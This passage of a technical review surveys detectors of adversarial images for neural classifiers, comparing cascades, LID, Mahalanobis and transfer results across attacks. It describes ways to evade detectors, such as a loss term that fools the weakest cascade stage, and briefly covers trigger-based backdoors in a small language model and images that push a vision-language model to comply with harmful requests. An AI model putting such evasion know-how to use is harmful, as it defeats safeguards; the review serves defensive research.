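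The accuracies are less impressive than they look if they refer to the whole test set. Because 5,000 of the 7,000 images are clean, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 71.4% of the time, and three of the five single-layer detectors on AlexNet do worse than that. The results also fit poorly with the early finding that suggested a cascade. A layer that cleared 80% of clean images and no adversarial ones would have an accuracy of at least 86% on this test set, and no single layer reached that.

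The cascade that scored 97.3% on evolved images was trained only on L-BFGS images. A genetic algorithm produced the evolved images by breeding pictures until a network labelled them with high confidence, and people can't recognise anything in them. Their statistics differ greatly from those of real photographs, so the result shows that the features can pick out unnatural images, which is easier than detecting a slightly altered photograph. The evolved images did not fool VGG-16 at all, so Li and Li could test them only on AlexNet.

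For the DeepFool test, however, they trained the cascade on DeepFool images, so the result doesn't show that a cascade trained on one attack recognises the other. It is still encouraging, because DeepFool makes small changes and was among the hardest attacks for Metzen and colleagues' subnetwork to detect.

### What to do with a flagged image

Li and Li also worked out when a system should refuse to answer. Let *p* be the probability that the image is clean, *e* the probability that the classifier mislabels it if it is clean, *c*_q the expected cost of answering on an adversarial image and *c*_a the cost of refusing. The system should answer if

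$$p\,e+(1-p)\,c_q<c_a$$

Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of clean images, and the loss is 1 for answering on an adversarial image and 0.2 for refusing. The system should then refuse whenever the probability of tampering, *p*, exceeds about 11%. The detector estimates *p*. In a test on ResNet-50 with equal numbers of clean and DeepFool images, Li and Li could make the system refuse every adversarial image, but it then also refused many clean ones.

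The system can try to repair the image instead of refusing. Li and Li replaced each pixel of the flagged images with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. After this blurring, the network's five most likely labels included the correct one for 73.0% of the images, compared with almost none before blurring and 86.5% for the original images.

Carlini and Wagner found that blurring also corrected 80% of low-confidence images from their own attack. But an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as another convolutional layer at the front of the network. When Carlini and Wagner did this, their attack needed no more distortion than before.

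### The re-test of the cascade

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the cascade for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained it on images from their own attack. They report that its first stage had a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% and 40% on CIFAR-10. They report false positive rates for the whole cascade of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

These figures are hard to interpret. Carlini and Wagner write that the cascade accepts an image as clean only if every stage accepts it, whereas in Li and Li's design one confident stage is enough. Carlini and Wagner also seem to count clean images as positives, because they give Li and Li's first stage a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0%, which matches the early finding about clearing 80% of clean images. Li and Li use the same convention in their supplement, which labels clean images 1 and adversarial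 ones 0, but not in their main text.

If clean images are the positives, the first stage on MNIST cleared 62% of clean digits and 37% of adversarial ones. Under Li and Li's rule, an adversarial digit can be cleared at any stage. If each stage independently cleared 37% of the adversarial digits that reached it, five stages would clear 90% and six would clear 94%. The reported 92% would then be the share of adversarial digits that the cascade missed.

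If adversarial images are the positives and any stage can flag an image, the same arithmetic gives the share of clean digits that the cascade wrongly flagged. The cascade is useless on either reading. The features are also weak on either reading, because the first stage's accuracy doesn't change. It is 62.5% on an equal mix of clean and adversarial digits and 58% on CIFAR-10.

Different thresholds would not have made the cascade work. A stage that clears 37% of adversarial images breaks Li and Li's requirement that it clear at most 2% or 3%. If the first stage's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for clean and adversarial digits, a threshold strict enough to send 98% of the adversarial digits to the next stage would clear only about 8% of the clean ones, so the cascade would hardly thin out the clean images.

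The re-test does not refute the ImageNet results, since it changed both the attack and the data. Image size may matter, because a 28 by 28 digit offers at most 784 positions in the first layer from which to estimate the statistics, compared with 50,176 for VGG-16. Li and Li's DeepFool result suggests that the features may work better on large photographs even when the distortion is small. Carlini and Wagner did not test this, and argued only that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

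### Whether the features block gradient attacks

Li and Li claim that an attacker can't use gradients against their detector because its features are "non-subdifferentiable", meaning that they lack even the generalised gradients that functions with kinks can have. The attacker would have to search without gradients, and the best such method Li and Li had tried could handle several hundred variables, while a colour image for VGG-16 has 150,528.

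The claim is much too strong. The largest value in a feature map has a gradient of 1 at its own position and 0 elsewhere. Max-pooling layers, which many networks contain, work the same way, and attackers can compute gradients through them without trouble. A percentile also depends on the values at only one or two positions, which can make its gradient awkward to use, but an attacker could smooth it by averaging over nearby values. The average of absolute values has a gradient unless one of the values is exactly zero.

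The cascade's yes-or-no decisions do have no useful gradient, but each SVM computes an ordinary score before it decides. Let *g*ᵢ be the score of stage *i*, higher for images that look adversarial, and let τᵢ be the threshold below which the stage clears the image. An attacker could add this term to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

$$\max\Big(0,\;\min_i\big(g_i(x')-\tau_i\big)\Big)$$

The term reaches zero as soon as one stage would classify the image as clean. The rule that keeps false alarms low therefore helps an attacker who knows the defence, because they only have to fool the weakest stage.

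Carlini and Wagner didn't run such an attack. They tested only an unaware attacker, reasoning that a defence that fails this test will fail the harder ones too. They therefore didn't test the claim about gradients, but there is little reason to believe it. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out that later attacks find adversarial examples from a system's decisions alone, and that a defence can look robust merely because the attack failed to optimise through it.

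### Measuring the distance from clean activations

Hidden layers remained popular for detecting adversarial examples. *SafetyNet* (2017) also used a support vector machine (SVM), but applied it to the late layers and gave it a curved boundary. It rounded the activations, the layers' outputs, to a few levels, so the SVM worked with a coarse code of which units were active.

Other detectors measured how far an input's activations lie from those of clean data, instead of learning a boundary between clean and adversarial inputs. Feinman and colleagues did this in 2017 with the last hidden layer. Their score is high if the input's activations are close to those of many training images with the same label. When Carlini and Wagner re-tested this method, it detected their attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals.

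Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks at how an input's neighbours are arranged rather than how near they are. It takes the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ from the input's activations to those of its *k* nearest clean neighbours and computes

$$\mathrm{LID}=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If an input's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.7. If they are at 3.2, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 9.8. In a space with many dimensions, most of the volume within a given distance lies near the edge, so neighbours at similar distances suggest many dimensions. The detector relies on adversarial inputs having a higher LID, which would be expected if they lie off the thin sheet of real images, in the much larger space around it.

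Lee and colleagues' detector of the same year uses the Mahalanobis distance. It describes the activations of each class by their average μ and assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. An input with activations *z* gets the score

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average after whitening. A small deviation along one of the last principal components can therefore raise it a great deal, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's method, but here the components are those of the activations. The detector computes this score at several layers and combines the results.

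Using one covariance matrix for all classes seems crude, because images may vary differently from class to class. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated a matrix for each class, with a method that reduces the influence of unusual training images. Their version matched or beat LID and Lee and colleagues' detector in easier tests, such as FGSM on CIFAR-10. But it did worse than Lee and colleagues' detector against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

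Zhang and colleagues think the estimates became unstable. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. The last hidden layer commonly has 512 activations, and a covariance matrix for that many has 131,328 distinct entries. The researchers reduced the number of dimensions first, but apparently not enough to make up for the lack of data. More generally, *AEGIS* (2026) describes both LID and the Mahalanobis detector as promising in controlled settings but often less effective on deeper networks and complex data.

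### Comparing layers with each other

Li and Li's cascade adds the features of one layer to those of the next, but unlike several recent detectors, it does not examine how an input changes through the network. One of these, by Yun and colleagues (2025), looks for large shifts confined to a few layers. *NeuroTrace* (2026) represents the network's processing of each input as a graph of activations and the dependencies between them.

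*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) condenses the output of each of four classifier stages into a list of 128 numbers and measures how similar the four lists are to one another. A small network turns the lists and their similarities into a score. The method is mainly meant to keep a detector usable when the operator replaces the classifier, which is a problem for every detector that reads hidden layers. An old detector attached directly to a new classifier had an average AUROC of 29.9%, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

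Their solution keeps the core of the old detector and trains an adapter that converts the new classifier's activations into a form the core can use. This raised the AUROC to 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, starting from scratch worked better. The adapter also needs the old classifier's activations as a reference, so the operator has to keep running both networks.

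The 87.7% looks strong because the attacks in these tests targeted the detector as well as the classifier, but the results suggest that better attacks would lower it. The detector's AUROC was 83.6% against single-step FGSM but 91.2% against a 100-step attack with the same distortion limit, even though more steps should make evasion easier. The attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and an attack can keep raising the classifier's loss long after the label has changed. The longer attacks may have used their steps for that rather than for evading the detector.

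### Adversarial inputs with normal activations

All these detectors assume that adversarial inputs produce unusual activations, but an attacker can try to keep the activations normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, regard this as the common weakness of detectors that use hidden layers. Most of their evidence comes from backdoors, hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model and set off by a trigger in the input.

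On a small language model, a Mahalanobis detector recognised inputs containing a fixed trigger phrase with an AUROC of 94%. The AUROC was 55% when the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, and 66% for a model trained further to make triggered and normal activations alike. These figures don't apply directly to adversarial examples, because an attacker who can only alter an image has less power than one who trains the model.

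Keenan and colleagues' own method uses the model's loss instead of its activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on the test input rises and falls. If the model handles the input normally, the input's loss should rise and fall together with the losses on some trusted inputs. The method achieved an AUROC of at least 98% for all of the backdoors above, but required much more computation. The only test on adversarial images was a small preliminary one on CIFAR-10, in which they formed groups separate from clean images.

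In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead train a detector on adversarial images with normal-looking activations. For each class, they pick up to 256 activations that best distinguish real members of the class from adversarial images that the classifier assigns to it. They make adversarial images that fool the classifier, mislead a second network and resemble real members of the class on those activations. The second network learns to give these images their original labels. The trained system flags an input if the second network assigns too little probability to the classifier's label. It does not use the selected activations.

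This method did substantially better than detectors based on Mahalanobis distance or hidden activations when the attacker targeted each detector directly and could change every colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Still, between 51% and 58% of the images that fooled the classifier also evaded the second network, at a false positive rate of about 5%. With an L2 limit of 3.0 instead, which allows a larger total change on CIFAR-10, 96% evaded it. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out the imitation of activations, they found that this step had mainly helped accuracy on clean images. Most of the gain in detection came from training the second network on attacks against itself.

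## How detectors fare against attacks they were not trained on

The outlier class, the detector networks and the cascade all learn from adversarial examples that the defender generates with one or more chosen attacks. An attacker can use a different attack, and may therefore evade detection without knowing that the detector exists.

### Why a detector learns the traces of particular attacks

Detectors learn to separate the clean images in their training set from the adversarial ones. Any feature that does this lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with fooling the classifier. FGSM shifts nearly every pixel by the same amount, a pattern that is easy to learn. JSMA changes only a few pixels, so a detector that relies on faint noise across the whole image may miss its changes.

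To see how a detector can fail, suppose it reduces each image to a single score. Clean images score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises every image's score by the same amount, which is larger for attacks that distort images more. If the scores follow a normal distribution and half of the training images are adversarial, the threshold with the fewest errors lies halfway between the clean and adversarial averages.

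| Amount the training attack adds | Threshold | Clean images flagged | Flagged when an attack adds 2 | Flagged when an attack adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 99.9% |

The detector trained on large changes to the image misses half of the small ones. Training on small changes instead produces a detector that catches nearly all the large ones but has a much higher false positive rate. Both detectors flag images from an attack only as often as clean images if the attack alters a feature that the detection score doesn't measure.

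### Larger and smaller changes

Metzen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in practice when they trained their detector on one attack at one distortion limit and tested it on the same attack at other limits. On both CIFAR-10 and the ten ImageNet classes, detectors trained on small changes worked reasonably well on larger ones, but detectors trained on large changes did poorly on small ones. The one clear exception was the L2 iterative attack on ImageNet, because training at the smallest limit had failed.

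Gong and colleagues, whose detector could also miss much smaller changes, treat this as a general limitation of the approach.

Training a detector on the smallest changes that still fool the classifier is the obvious approach, but small changes are the hardest to learn from, as the ImageNet failure shows. The resulting detector may also flag more clean images, and Metzen and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show how large that increase would be.

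### From one attack to another

Grosse and colleagues trained their outlier class on one attack and tested it on another, using MNIST.

| Trained on | Tested on | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 77.2% | 20.8% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.6 | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 9.6% | 90.4% |

The model trained on JSMA caught most FGSM images, and at the higher strengths it caught a larger share of them than of JSMA images. The model trained on FGSM was almost useless against JSMA.

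To explain this, Grosse and colleagues examined the clean digits that each model wrongly put in the outlier class. The model trained on JSMA made some of these errors, while the model trained on FGSM made hardly any. They suggest that JSMA images lie between the digit classes and FGSM images lie in a separate region. If so, a model can recognise FGSM images with a boundary far from all the digits, which leaves JSMA images on the clean side. To recognise JSMA images, it has to draw the boundary tightly around each digit class, which also excludes FGSM images. Ideally, a defender would train on samples from everywhere except where real digits lie, but Grosse and colleagues note that this is infeasible.

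Part of the gap may come from how they ran the attacks. They computed both on the model with the outlier class, so the attacker was not strictly unaware of the defence. Their version of JSMA steered away from the outlier class, but FGSM did not. When they made JSMA images on a separate model without an outlier class, a defended model flagged 97% of them, compared with 84% of those computed directly on the defended model. They did not test the FGSM-trained model on images made on a separate model, so 9.6% may be too low for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

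Detectors transfer more easily between close variants of one attack. Carlini and Wagner trained the outlier-class defense and Gong and colleagues' detector on images from an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. On MNIST, both still detected images from a targeted attack.

Metzen and colleagues ran the most systematic early comparison, using five attacks on the ten ImageNet classes. The table shows some of their results, given as detector accuracy on an equal mix of clean and altered images.

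| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative, L∞ | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% |
| Iterative, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% |

These accuracies understate the drop in detection rate. The false positive rate does not depend on the attack, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from a lower true positive rate. When the FGSM-trained detector's accuracy falls from 89% to 61%, its true positive rate must fall by twice as much, 56 percentage points. If its false positive rate is 11%, it catches 89% of FGSM images but only 33% of DeepFool images.

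Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones, but the details differ between datasets. On ImageNet, the detectors trained on DeepFool did well on every other attack, but on CIFAR-10 they did not. Detectors transferred well between the L2 and L∞ versions of an attack on CIFAR-10, whereas on ImageNet the detector trained on the L2 iterative attack had an accuracy of only 61% on the L∞ version.

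The difference with DeepFool might be due to where the detectors were attached. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues attached the DeepFool detectors to a late layer, where other attacks were harder to detect, but on ImageNet they used the same layer for every attack. They did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a defender cannot assume that the best attack to train on for one dataset and network will be the best for another.

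Metzen and colleagues use the consistency of attacks to explain both why detectors work and why they can transfer to attacks they weren't trained on. Two attacks that follow similar gradients will often change an input in similar ways, but a new attack doesn't have to make similar changes.

A defender can also train a detector on many attacks at once, which Metzen and colleagues considered essential for security applications. But good results on those attacks are weak evidence that the detector will catch a new one. *NeuroTrace* trains its detector on a mixture of attacks but avoids calling the result "attack-agnostic" because the detector has seen examples of every attack in the test. As a stricter test, it trains the detector on attacks that use the classifier's internals and tests it on attacks that don't, then swaps the two groups.

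### Failing on an attack from the training data

The best-known bad result for Metzen and colleagues' detector came from an attack it was trained on, so it doesn't show a failure to generalise. Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on their own attack, and it caught only 81% of the attack's images, at a false positive rate of 28%, even though the attacker was unaware of the detector.

The detector would catch far fewer adversarial images at a lower false positive rate. If the scores of clean and adversarial images are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images would catch about 19% of adversarial ones.

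If a detector misses JSMA because it was trained only on FGSM, the defender can add JSMA images to the training data. But if it does badly on an attack it was trained on, more examples of that attack may not help much. Either the attack leaves too little trace for this type of detector to find, or training did not teach the detector to recognize the traces that are there. The second explanation is plausible because this detector was hard to train.

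Carlini and Wagner had seen the same detector catch 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, and they concluded that weak attacks give a biased view of a defence. Their result also limits what better generalisation could achieve. A detector trained on FGSM would still have done poorly against their attack even if it had matched one trained on that attack.

### Widening the training data

Several recent detectors aim specifically at unfamiliar attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery*, create artificial training examples instead of collecting more attacks:

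1. Apply a common attack such as FGSM to clean images and record the statistics of the changes it makes.
2. Vary these statistics continuously, to get many slightly different kinds of noise.
3. Draw noise from these varied distributions and use masks to confine it to scattered parts of the image.
4. Add it to half of the clean images and train a detector to tell the two halves apart.

The masks matter because an ordinary FGSM change covers the whole image, while other attacks may change only small areas. The method assumes that the noise from unseen attacks resembles the varied noise. This is plausible for attacks that add small changes to pixel values, but an attacker can use a method that differs greatly from FGSM.

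*AED-PADA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the examples from each attack as a separate domain, a body of data with its own statistics. It first selects a few "principal" attacks to represent the rest. It then applies unsupervised domain adaptation, a family of techniques for adapting a classifier from labelled data in some domains to unlabelled data in another.

Detectors that use unsupervised domain adaptation reportedly outperform earlier detectors. However, this method normally trains on unlabelled inputs from the new domain, so a defender would already need to have collected images from the new attack, even if nobody had identified them as adversarial. This is an easier problem than recognising the first image from an attack that nobody has seen.

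### Features that do not depend on the classifier

Another approach is to measure general properties of the image and pass them to a small detector. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image with 51 numbers. Nine summarise how much fine and coarse detail the image contains, 39 summarise the strength and direction of brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a set of clean images. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

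The experiments used FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet images, with 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 clean images for each. The detector's accuracy was 97.8% to 99.9% when it was trained and tested on the same attack, and 86.2% to 99.6% when the attacks differed. Two earlier detectors averaged 83% to 86% on the same kind of test.

The lowest accuracy came from the small neural network when it was trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack and tested on DAmageNet. Yet its AUROC on those images was 99.2%, so it nearly always gave adversarial images higher scores than clean ones, and most of its errors came from a badly placed threshold. If the scores for clean and adversarial images were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would have given an accuracy of about 95%. A defender could often avoid much of this loss of accuracy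 by setting the threshold on clean images alone, for example so that it flags 5% of them.

XGBoost was usually the most accurate of the three classifiers on familiar attacks, and the support vector machine the least. On unfamiliar attacks, however, the support vector machine averaged about 97% and XGBoost about 95%, although these averages include a mixed test set that also contains the training attack. XGBoost is the more flexible classifier and may have learned finer details of its training attack that didn't help it detect other attacks.

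Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear classifier can separate clean and adversarial images using these features. They construct a boundary between one clean image and its altered copy. Such a boundary exists for any two different points, and each pair of images may need a different one. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a single detector can separate all clean images from all adversarial ones, let alone those from an unknown attack.

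A further test used images altered to make a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, comply with harmful requests. The detector's accuracy was 86.8% at the smallest limit tested, which let each colour value change by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, and 98.2% with no limit. Many other tests use a limit of 8. None of the tests involved an attacker trying to evade the detector. Such an attacker could look for changes that leave the 51 numbers nearly the same.

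*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a similar level of transfer. Its detector was trained on fast-gradient and PGD images made for one network and tested on the Carlini–Wagner attack and three others, with accuracy between 93.5% and 97.5%. It caught at least 98% of the adversarial images in each test. Most of its errors were false alarms, which occurred on about 5% to 11% of clean images. With images made for a different network, accuracy was between 87% and 96%.

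### Using a vision-language model

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, protect CLIP-type models, which match images with text. Their detector compares each image with a fixed collection of general phrases in seven categories. It computes 43 numbers from the similarities, including measures of how strongly the image matches each category, whether related phrases get similar scores, and how much the scores change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small neural network turns these numbers into a detection score.

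In their main test of generalisation, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector only on PGD images and tested it on four other attacks. They used three versions of the model and three datasets (CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10). The AUROC was between 90.1% and 99.8%. The table shows the results for one version of the model on CIFAR-10.

| Test attack | AUROC, trained on the same attack | AUROC, trained on PGD |
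|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| MI-FGSM, an iterative FGSM with momentum | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Flow, which warps the image | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| AutoAttack | 99.0% | 97.8% |

The result for the warping attack is encouraging because this attack moves parts of the image around instead of adding noise to the pixels. The AutoAttack result is less surprising, since much of AutoAttack works like PGD and it had the same distortion limit.

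A detector with an AUROC of 90% can still miss many adversarial images at a low false positive rate. A reduced version of the detector, tested on PGD, had an AUROC of 94.7% but caught only 74% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%. If the scores for clean and adversarial images are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 94.7% implies almost exactly this figure. Under the same assumption, an AUROC of 90.4% corresponds to catching about 58% of adversarial images at that false positive rate.

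Some of the attacks were also easy to detect by other means. For the same version of the model on Tiny-ImageNet, a baseline that uses only the model's highest class probability had an AUROC of at least 99.4% on every attack. It beat the PGD-trained detector on all four unseen attacks, without training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, however, the baseline had an AUROC of only 70.4% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the 43 numbers did add information there.

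Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks designed to evade the detector. Its average AUROC over three such attacks was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. The detector still did better than four others based on distances between the model's internal representations, but it scored much lower than it had against attackers who were unaware of it.

*GraphRectify*, also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, transfers a detector to a new classifier rather than to new kinds of attack. The detector trains on PGD, and all four attacks in the tests try to evade it. Every attack can change each colour value by at most 8, so the tests don't cover smaller limits or other measures of distortion. The choice of threshold matters here too, since the detector had an AUROC of 87.7% but was right only 70.8% of the time at its fixed threshold.

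## Why detection gets worse on natural images

Two of the detectors in the 2017 re-test, the outlier class and Gong and colleagues' network, worked well on handwritten digits. After training on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, they caught 98.5% and 98% of new adversarial digits when the attacker didn't know about the detectors. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could detect 70% of adversarial images only by also flagging 40% of clean ones. If the scores of clean and adversarial images are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images would catch only about 6% of adversarial ones.

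Not every detector follows this pattern. The MMD test missed the Carlini–Wagner attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Li and Li's cascade did almost as badly on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. But five detectors caught most of the attack's MNIST digits and were also tested against it on CIFAR-10, where four did much worse and one did better.

### Blank borders on MNIST

MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 by 28 frame, so the pixels near the edge are almost always zero. Attacks usually change some of these pixels slightly, which leaves a mark that clean digits don't have.

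Carlini and Wagner noticed this when they re-tested Hendrycks and Gimpel's PCA-based detector. For each principal component *j*, they averaged the size of the coefficient over *N* images:

$$S(j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|c_j(x_i)\big|$$

Clean and adversarial digits had similar averages on the first principal components but very different averages on the last ones. The last 74 of the 784 components lie mostly on the border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the last 85 coefficients on MNIST, so most of its score comes from these 74.

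Whitening greatly magnifies any change there. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the variances of all 784 pixels add up to at most 196. A component with less than 10⁻³⁰ of that total has a standard deviation below 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so moving a digit by 0.001 along it changes the whitened coefficient by more than 70 billion standard deviations. The component's true variance is probably zero, with the measured value coming from rounding error. This magnification explains both the perfect AUROC on MNIST and the FGSM digits that scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average.

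A much simpler detector would do the same job by listing the pixels that are blank in every training digit and flagging any image in which one of them is not blank. It would also flag an unaltered scan with a speck of dust in the border, and Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker might avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

The outlier class and Gong and colleagues' network also work on raw pixels, so they may have learned the same shortcut. Carlini and Wagner did not report testing this. One way to check would be to let the attack change only the inner pixels and see whether the detection rate stays near 98%.

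Photographs in CIFAR-10 fill the whole frame and have no such margin. Carlini and Wagner repeated the component comparison on CIFAR-10 and found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

### The disagreement about CIFAR-10

Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 92.8% for the same detector on CIFAR-10, against an iterative attack. Both results may be correct, because the attacks and the statistics differed.

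Hendrycks and Gimpel's attack probably changed the images more than the Carlini–Wagner attack in the re-test did. The average L2 distortion was 0.43 in another of their CIFAR-10 experiments with the same step size, compared with 0.169 in the re-test.

An attack adds variance to the last coefficients in proportion to the square of its length, so a similar change that is 2.5 times shorter adds about 6.5 times less variance. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, dividing the shift that gives an AUROC of 92.8% by 6.5 lowers the AUROC to about 59%. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the size of the change could explain most of the disagreement.

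The two papers also used different statistics. Hendrycks and Gimpel combined 573 coefficients of a single image into one score, while Carlini and Wagner averaged one component at a time over many images. If an attack raised the variance of every coefficient by 10%, the average size of each coefficient would rise by only 5%, which is easy to overlook in a plot. But the combined score would have an AUROC of about 87% if the clean coefficients were independent and normally distributed. Carlini and Wagner gave no AUROC for the detector on CIFAR-10, so their comparison does not rule out a weak signal.

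Even an AUROC of 92.8% is much less useful than the 100% on MNIST. If the scores are normally distributed, a detector with an AUROC of 92.8% catches about 40% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Smaller changes fool the classifier

An attacker needs a much smaller change to fool a classifier on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The table compares the average distortion of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the undefended classifiers in the re-test. Dividing the L2 length of the change by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the typical change to each value, on a scale where the full range of brightness is 1.

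| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average L2 distortion | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Typical change per value | 0.073 | 0.003 |
| The same in 8-bit grey levels | 18.7 | 0.8 |

The typical change is about 24 times smaller on CIFAR-10, and is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Detectors that measure variance are affected even more, because variance depends on the square of the change, which is almost 600 times smaller.

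*Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) attributes the better detection on MNIST to the dataset's lack of variety. Handwritten digits of the same class look much alike, so a classifier classifies them with very high confidence, and an attacker has to change them more to overcome that confidence.

FGSM shows the same contrast. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that their MNIST classifier was still 77% accurate after every pixel was changed by 32 on the 0–255 scale, and they needed a change of 80 to reduce that to 9%. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8 reduced accuracy from 89% to 14%.

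Their experiments also help to separate the effect of distortion from other differences between the datasets. They tested eight detectors on four datasets against attackers unaware of the detector. Five of the eight are useful here:

- The detector based on natural scene statistics describes local contrast with 18 numbers and passes them to a support vector machine trained on adversarial images.
- LID, described earlier, looks at how an input's neighbours are arranged.
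- MagNet uses networks trained on clean images to reconstruct the input, and flags it if the reconstruction is poor.
- NIC checks whether the activations in each layer, and the way they change from one layer to the next, resemble those of clean images.
- Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by using fewer colours, and flags it if the classifier's probabilities change too much.

The table shows the share of successful FGSM images that each detector flagged. The column headings give the change to each pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

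| Detector | MNIST, 32 | CIFAR-10, 32 | CIFAR-10, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | 100% | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| LID | 81.7% | 94.2% | 53.0% |
| MagNet | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| NIC | 100% | 87.3% | 43.6% |
| Feature squeezing | 97.8% | 32.8% | 29.3% |

NIC had a false positive rate of about 10%, and the other detectors stayed below 7%. With a change of 32 on both datasets, the first three detectors did about as well on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, or better. They did worse on CIFAR-10 only when the change was smaller. With those smaller changes, MagNet flagged adversarial images no more often than clean ones.

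Feature squeezing, however, did badly on CIFAR-10 even when the change was as large as on MNIST. This may be partly because it can't simplify CIFAR-10 images as much. On MNIST, it rounds every pixel to pure black or white, which erases a change of 32 grey levels to a blank background and hardly affects the digit. On CIFAR-10, Aldahdooh and colleagues kept 32 levels per colour, about 8 grey levels apart, so most of the same change survives the rounding.

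### Clean photographs vary more

A detector has to distinguish an attack from the ordinary differences between clean images. Photographs contain texture, camera noise and compression artifacts, which, like attacks, produce small differences between neighbouring pixels.

Suppose a photograph contains random noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels. An attack that adds an independent change of 0.8 levels raises the standard deviation to about 2.15, an increase of less than 8%. Two clean photographs can easily differ by more than that if one was taken in poor light. On the blank background of an MNIST digit, where the noise is zero, a change much smaller than the usual 19 grey levels would stand out.

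Detectors that use hidden layers face a similar difficulty. One example is Feinman and colleagues' detector based on the last hidden layer, which uses a method called kernel density estimation. If *z* stands for the input's activations, $X_t$ for the set of training images with the label the classifier gave the input, and $z_s$ for the activations of one of them, the score is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z_s\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

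The width σ determines how close a training image has to be to count, and the detector flags inputs with a low score.

The detector failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of adversarial images scored higher than their originals. An attack can therefore make an image look more typical of the wrong class than the original did of the right one. A defender could not fix this by flagging high scores instead, because the 80% comes from comparing each image with its original, which the defender does not have.

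Carlini and Wagner think the detector works on MNIST because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image to the class of the training images it most resembles. A similar method had defended MNIST well in earlier work. Digits of one class look much alike, but two photographs of trucks may have little in common.

The detector is not always reliable on MNIST either. Aldahdooh and colleagues combined kernel density with the dropout method described below and trained the combination separately on each attack. Averaged over 19 attack settings, it caught 53% of adversarial digits at a false positive rate of 2.3%. It caught almost none of the digits made with one version of PGD.

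### False alarms on noisy and compressed images

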